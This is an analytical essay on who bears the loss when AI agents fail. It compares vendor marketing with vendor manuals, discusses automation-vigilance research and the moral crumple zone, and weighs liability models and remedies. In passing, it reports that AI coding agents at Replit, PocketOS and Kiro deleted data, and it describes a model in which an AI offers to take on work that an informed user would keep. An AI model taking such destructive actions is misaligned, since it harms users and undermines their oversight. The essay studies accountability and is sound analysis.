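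| Lost profit, €20,000 | The shop owner | The vendor, under the contract | The disclaimer, the cap and the exclusion of lost profits |

If the agent is defective, the customer can recover from the vendor the whole €11,500 for his hand, sofa and photos, even if the employee was mostly to blame. Under the rules in Key Largo, a jury that divided fault the same way would make the vendor pay only a third, or about €3,800. The customer could instead sue the shop for the employee's carelessness, but he can't collect twice. The reasoning in *Moffatt* would support his claim for the spare heater, though an Irish court wouldn't have to follow it.

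In California, neither the vendor nor the shop could argue that the agent had acted on its own. The vendor could still blame the employee or dispute that its online service is a product.

The owner's position is much worse than the customer's, because the directive protects only the injured person from the vendor's contract terms. If those terms include an indemnity like the one Microsoft's business customers give for injuries, the vendor can pay the customer €11,500 and then claim it back from the owner. Including the refund and her lost profit, the owner would lose €31,560, and she could recover at most €360 under a cap of one year's fees. An Irish court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if the vendor's own design caused the fire, but she would have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

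## Do unclear autonomy claims shift responsibility to users?

The argument that vendors shift responsibility onto users has five steps:

1. In its marketing, the vendor suggests that the user can stop watching the agent, so she watches less.
2. In its manual, the vendor asks her to keep watching.
3. She can't keep it up, because people are bad at watching something that usually works.
4. Her contract makes her bear the loss when the agent fails.
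5. After a failure, the vendor points to her settings or her approval.

If all five are true of a product, the vendor sells her the freedom not to watch and then blames her for not watching. The cases support some steps much better than others:

| | Suggestion to watch less | Request for supervision | How supervision worked | Who bears the loss | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto browse | "Sit back" | Monitor the agent | No data on this product | The user, according to the help page | No known case |
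| Claude Code | "Risky ones are blocked" | Review high-stakes changes | Testers approved 86% of dangerous commands | The user, in bypass mode | No known case |
| Replit | Build an app by describing it | Not known | Lemkin found out afterwards | Lemkin, until the rollback worked | Apology and redesign |
| PocketOS | "Destructive Guardrails", according to Crane | Approve each command | Nine seconds, approval setting unknown | PocketOS and its customers | Railway noted the broad token but changed its API |
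| Kiro | "Without constant intervention" | Choose trusted commands carefully | Not known | Amazon | "User error" |
| Tesla Autopilot | The name and a video | "A fully attentive driver" | 23 strikeouts in three months | McGee and Tesla, according to the jury | Tesla called the danger of distraction obvious |

No case documents the whole chain, from a contrast between marketing and manuals to blaming the user afterwards. The evidence is strongest for the contrast and weakest for the blame. Amazon made the clearest accusation of user error, but the user was its own engineer. Replit could have blamed a paying customer, but its chief executive apologised instead.

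The table also can't show that one step caused the next. Crane said he thought PocketOS was protected, which suggests that Cursor's and Railway's assurances affected him. But Lemkin typed eleven warnings in capital letters, so marketing hadn't made him careless.

### One car, two names

The best evidence that wording affects vigilance comes from driver-assistance systems. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reported a telephone survey that asked 2,005 drivers about the names of five such systems, with two names chosen at random for each driver. All five systems need constant supervision. According to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". For names such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist", the figure was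 33% or lower. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

The interviewers gave only the names and didn't mention the carmakers. Many drivers had presumably heard of Autopilot anyway, so their answers may reflect Tesla's publicity as well as the name itself. The survey measured opinions rather than behavior, and people may be more careful when they are actually driving.

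In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) had 90 people drive the same Cadillac on a real road. Half learned to use a system called "DriveAssist" and half a system called "AutonoDrive". The DriveAssist training emphasized the system's limits, while the AutonoDrive training emphasized its capabilities. Both gave the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver put her hands behind her head and smiled, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

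After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to pay attention to the road at all times. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. During the drive, they kept their hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. The system permits hands-free driving, so this indicates confidence rather than rule-breaking. When the car unexpectedly handed back control, the share of drivers who took more than four seconds to respond didn't differ significantly between the groups.

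The name and the training changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. It does weaken a common defence of bold marketing, that the manual contains the warning. Almost everyone in the experiment had received and understood the warning, and the emphasis still changed what they expected the car to do.

The effect may not last, though. After driving, the DriveAssist group became more confident too, and the groups then differed on only three of the eight collision scenarios. Singer and Jenness also cite a 2015 study in which drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never experienced. Similarly, a shop owner whose agent has merged records correctly for three months could easily forget even a carefully worded warning from the vendor.

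Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with a software agent, though one could have gone unnoticed in such a new field. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving two groups the same agent under different names and counting how often each group caught a planted error. Amazon may already have relevant data, because it renamed Kiro's "Autopilot" mode "Accept file changes" in some chats. It could compare how often people interrupted the agent before and after the change, but it introduced a new permission menu at the same time, which could also explain any difference.

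### "An impossible task"

Even a user who expects mistakes may be unable to keep watching for them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

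Even an attentive operator can struggle to supervise automation. If a computer makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator can't check each one in time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has "an impossible task". The operator's skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has to take over in an emergency may be worse at the job than before it was automated.

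*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", even though agents give users much more to look at than a quiet control panel does. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plans, tools and results, which appear faster than users can properly review them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. The paper argues that responsibility for oversight falls "almost entirely on users" while the means to exercise it are "virtually absent". "Virtually absent" is somewhat overstated, since agents now come with plans, logs, stop buttons and approval settings, but a stop button only helps users who have noticed a problem.

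Supervision can still help users avoid manipulation. In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised a web agent on sites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices such as accepting an unwanted extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. But supervision took mental effort and narrowed their attention. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

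People may also decide that supervising an agent closely isn't worth the effort. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turns "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". The study found that people tend to supervise less as their confidence grows, which is reasonable if the confidence is justified.

Bainbridge thought that failures that take only seconds require a reliable automatic response, however expensive. She also thought that if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process shouldn't be built. The deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, was such a failure, and Railway's 48-hour delay is the kind of automatic response she called for.

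### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misunderstood what was happening and stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already recognised that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. The pilots also had little practice at flying by hand, because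 the automation usually flew the plane.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification standards, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This one had done so, so by those standards only the pilots could have failed. A permission prompt can have a similar effect. If a vendor promises only that its agent will ask first, any mistake looks like the user's once the agent has asked.

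*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends medicines that a patient shouldn't take, the nurse who serves as the human in the loop may be blamed for not catching the error.

Elish writes about who seems to be at fault, not who is legally liable, and doesn't claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. For example, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and the public heard about it only after months of investigation. Elish expects operators to be blamed when an accident gets immediate public attention and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

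The people in the agent cases fit this description only partly. McGee could have looked at the road, and PocketOS could have kept its token somewhere safer, so each deserved some blame. The engineer who used Kiro may fit better, but Amazon hasn't published enough to settle it. The headlines also differed, with newspapers blaming "human error" for the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but many blaming a "rogue" AI for the deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

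Blaming the AI doesn't necessarily help the user, because software can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that if a jury assigns some of the fault to an AI system, either a business or user must pay more or the victim must receive less. One legal argument treats the AI as an employee, which would make its employer responsible for the AI's entire share of the fault.

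Suppose a Pennsylvania jury assigned 50% of the fault to the shop's AI agent, 35% to the agent's vendor and 15% to the shop's owner. If the court treated the agent as the owner's employee, her share would rise to 65%. That is above the state's 60% threshold for holding one defendant liable for the whole loss, so she could have to pay all of it and then try to recover the vendor's 35%.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly warns that saying agents "decide" or "understand" moves accountability onto "a non-existent subject". The paper would put all the responsibility on the people who configure the agent. That would stop a company from using its agent's autonomy as an excuse, but the shop owner configures her agent too, so a rule aimed at vendors could end up applying mostly to her.

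### What vagueness adds

Complaints about autonomy claims often merge three problems. Some claims, such as "digital labor", are too vague for a buyer to test. Others may each be clear but contradict each other, so users can't follow both, as when Google invites them to sit back on one page and asks them to monitor the agent on another. The third problem is terms that explicitly assign blame to users, such as Microsoft's clause making them "solely responsible" for Copilot's Actions.

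The remedies differ as well. A vendor can fix a vague claim by defining its terms, and a contradiction by putting the warning beside the slogan. Neither change would affect a clause like Microsoft's, under which the user would bear the loss even if every advertisement were exact.

But vagueness can make the loss larger. Suppose the shop owner's agent makes 1,000 payments a year and gets one in 200 wrong, and each error costs $400 on average. Checking each payment takes her a minute and catches four errors out of five. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the checks cost $500 and save $1,600, so she should make them. But if she believes from the advertising that the agent gets only one payment in 2,000 wrong, she expects the checks to save just $160 and skips them.

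| | Cost of checking | Errors she pays for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the error rate | $500 | $400 | $900 |
| She trusts the advertising | None | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The contract is the same in both rows. The false impression costs her $1,100 a year, and the vendor bears none of it.

Vague reassurance may also discourage users from complaining. Elish notes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A user who has repeatedly read that she is in control may well blame herself for a bad payment. But a bold claim can also hurt the vendor, and the name "Autopilot" helped bring the Key Largo case before a jury.

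### The price of an unreliable agent

An economic model published on 30 November helps to explain the vendor's incentives. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Delegation and Oversight*, imagines a provider, a user and an AI. The provider sells products that differ in price, in how much work the user can delegate, and in how many tools she gets for guiding and overseeing it. The user gets a value of 1 if she does the work herself. If she delegates all of it and nothing goes wrong, she gets *x*, which is more than 1. Delegated work also has an expected cost from errors, here called *L*, which is lower when the AI is more reliable or the tools are better. If she delegates a share *q* of the work, her expected value before paying for the product is:

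1 − *q* + *q*(*x* − *L*)

If the user knew *L*, she would delegate only when *x* − *L* was at least 1. But only the AI has information about its reliability on a particular task. It offers to continue whenever *x* − *L* is at least 0, because its objective counts a good result but not what the user could have achieved by keeping the work. When *x* − *L* is at least 0 but less than 1, the AI therefore offers to do work that an informed user would have kept.

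In a simplified example, *x* is 1.5 and *L* is either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability. The AI offers to continue in both cases. The user delegates because she gets 1.1 on average, more than the 1 she would get by working alone. When the AI is unreliable (*L* = 0.7), she gets only 0.8 and would have done better by herself.

She would pay at most 0.1 for this product (1.1 minus 1). Errors therefore reduce what the provider can charge, even though the user bears them. This is a good economic defence of disclaimers, because an informed customer pays less for a product that leaves the risk with her.

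The defence works only if customers are informed, as Caro-Burnett assumes. Users in the model know how much the product can do alone and how likely each degree of reliability is, so the model includes no vague or false claims. If a slogan instead convinced a user that the AI is reliable nine times in ten, she would expect 1.34 from delegating and pay up to 0.34 for a product worth 0.1 to her. At that price she would end up with 0.76, less than if she had never bought it. The provider would also have less reason to reduce errors, because errors would no longer lower the price.

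Another of the model's results is more favorable to vendors. Under its main conditions, the provider gives better oversight tools to users who delegate more work, because those users gain more from accuracy. Caro-Burnett found a similar pattern among 35 real AI configurations, but chose them as illustrations and scored them with ChatGPT's help. The model leaves out Bainbridge's problem, since it assumes that better tools reduce errors without taking any of the user's attention. It includes legal liability only as one possible part of the provider's costs, so it can't show whether vendors or users should bear the loss.

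### In defence of vendors

Users make important choices, such as which accounts an agent can reach, and many choose bypass mode. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that the end user has "the final responsibility" for the decision to use the service. But it also gives the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intentions, "the ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm". A user who turns off every check has a weak complaint, but one who keeps the default settings has a much better one because the vendor chose those settings.

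Vendors also can't see most of what surrounds their agents, such as PocketOS's token. This is a strong reply when the loss depends on the customer's own setup. It is weaker when the loss depends on how often the agent misreads requests or people approve prompts without reading them, because a vendor can measure both across thousands of users, while each user sees only her own sessions.

A clause that makes the user solely responsible for everything can't follow from its most persuasive defence, which is that whoever can most easily prevent a loss should sometimes bear it, even if somebody else made the mistake. That party isn't always the user. The principle puts the loss from an exposed token on the customer, but the loss from an instant, irreversible deletion on the host that could have delayed it. If a classifier treats a vague request as consent, the vendor is best placed to fix it.

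There is also no good evidence that vendors write vague claims to shift blame. Marketing staff want the product to sound attractive, lawyers want a contract that protects the company, and perhaps nobody has compared the marketing with the contract. The effect on the user is the same, but a company that hasn't noticed a contradiction may be willing to fix it.

### Three remedies

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent does not exceed that level, to an outside body such as a government institute or a nonprofit. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it when the tools or the environment changed.

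They suggest finding an agent's level by running it first with no help, then adding approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it passes a chosen score. A buyer could use the result to estimate how much of her time the agent needs. But the test conflicts with their own distinction between autonomy and capability. A bad agent built to act alone would fail the first round, and the test might give it a low level because it needed help.

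Certificates would also go out of date quickly, since vendors update agents often and customers connect new tools to them. A certificate for an agent that asks before important actions could create a moral crumple zone, as the autopilot standards did. The agent would have met its standard by asking, so the user who clicked "approve" would look like the only one who had failed.

Staufer and colleagues found that vendors rely on safety reports about the underlying model. Safety reports on finished agents would fill that gap. A useful report would cover the agent's tools, default permissions and known failures, and how many errors people catch when responding to its prompts. Vendors can object that every customer's setup is different and that few customers would read the report. Standard test setups would partly answer the first objection, and journalists, insurers and large buyers could read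 the reports for everyone else. A harder problem is that critics can quote a candid report against the vendor, as they can with Anthropic's trial of approval prompts.

The most restrictive proposal is not to build fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", whereas L5 depends on the user's role. Their proposal might therefore allow an L5 agent with a fixed set of tools, although nobody could redirect it.

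A ban on that definition probably wouldn't have prevented the cases here. Cursor's agent needed only one command, in a product that asked for approval by default. Keeping people in control also gives them more to supervise. Mitchell and Ghosh address this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, written with Samir Passi, which recommends that developers add pauses at important points and help users regain their understanding of a task, and that employers rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. These measures would make human control more realistic but would also take up some of the time the agent saves.

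### A claim that a buyer can check

A vendor doesn't have to wait for a certificate or a law to write a clearer claim. Suppose one advertises, "Sit back while our agent pays your suppliers." With invented figures, it could write this instead:

> This agent pays invoices of up to $500 from suppliers you have approved. It works at L4, which means it pays these invoices alone and asks you about all others. Your role is to check the name, account number and amount when it asks, and to review the list of payments every week. In October 2026, we tested version 4 on 10,000 invoices that it could pay without asking, and it paid 8 wrongly. If it makes a wrong payment without asking you, we refund you, up to $5,000 a year. If you approve a payment and the details we showed you were accurate, you bear the loss.

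The shop owner can now estimate how many payments will go wrong. If she has 1,000 such invoices a year, averaging $200, she should expect about 0.8 wrong payments, worth $160. She also knows which payments need her attention and when she will have to pay for a mistake. If the vendor charges $360 a year, refunds would cost it nearly half the fee, so it has a strong reason to reduce the error rate before it advertises.

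The new claim is longer and less appealing, and her invoices may be messier than the ones in the test. The vendor would also have to repeat the test for version 5. It could keep a short slogan on the billboard and put the full claim on the screen where she turns the agent on, because that is where she decides how closely to watch it.
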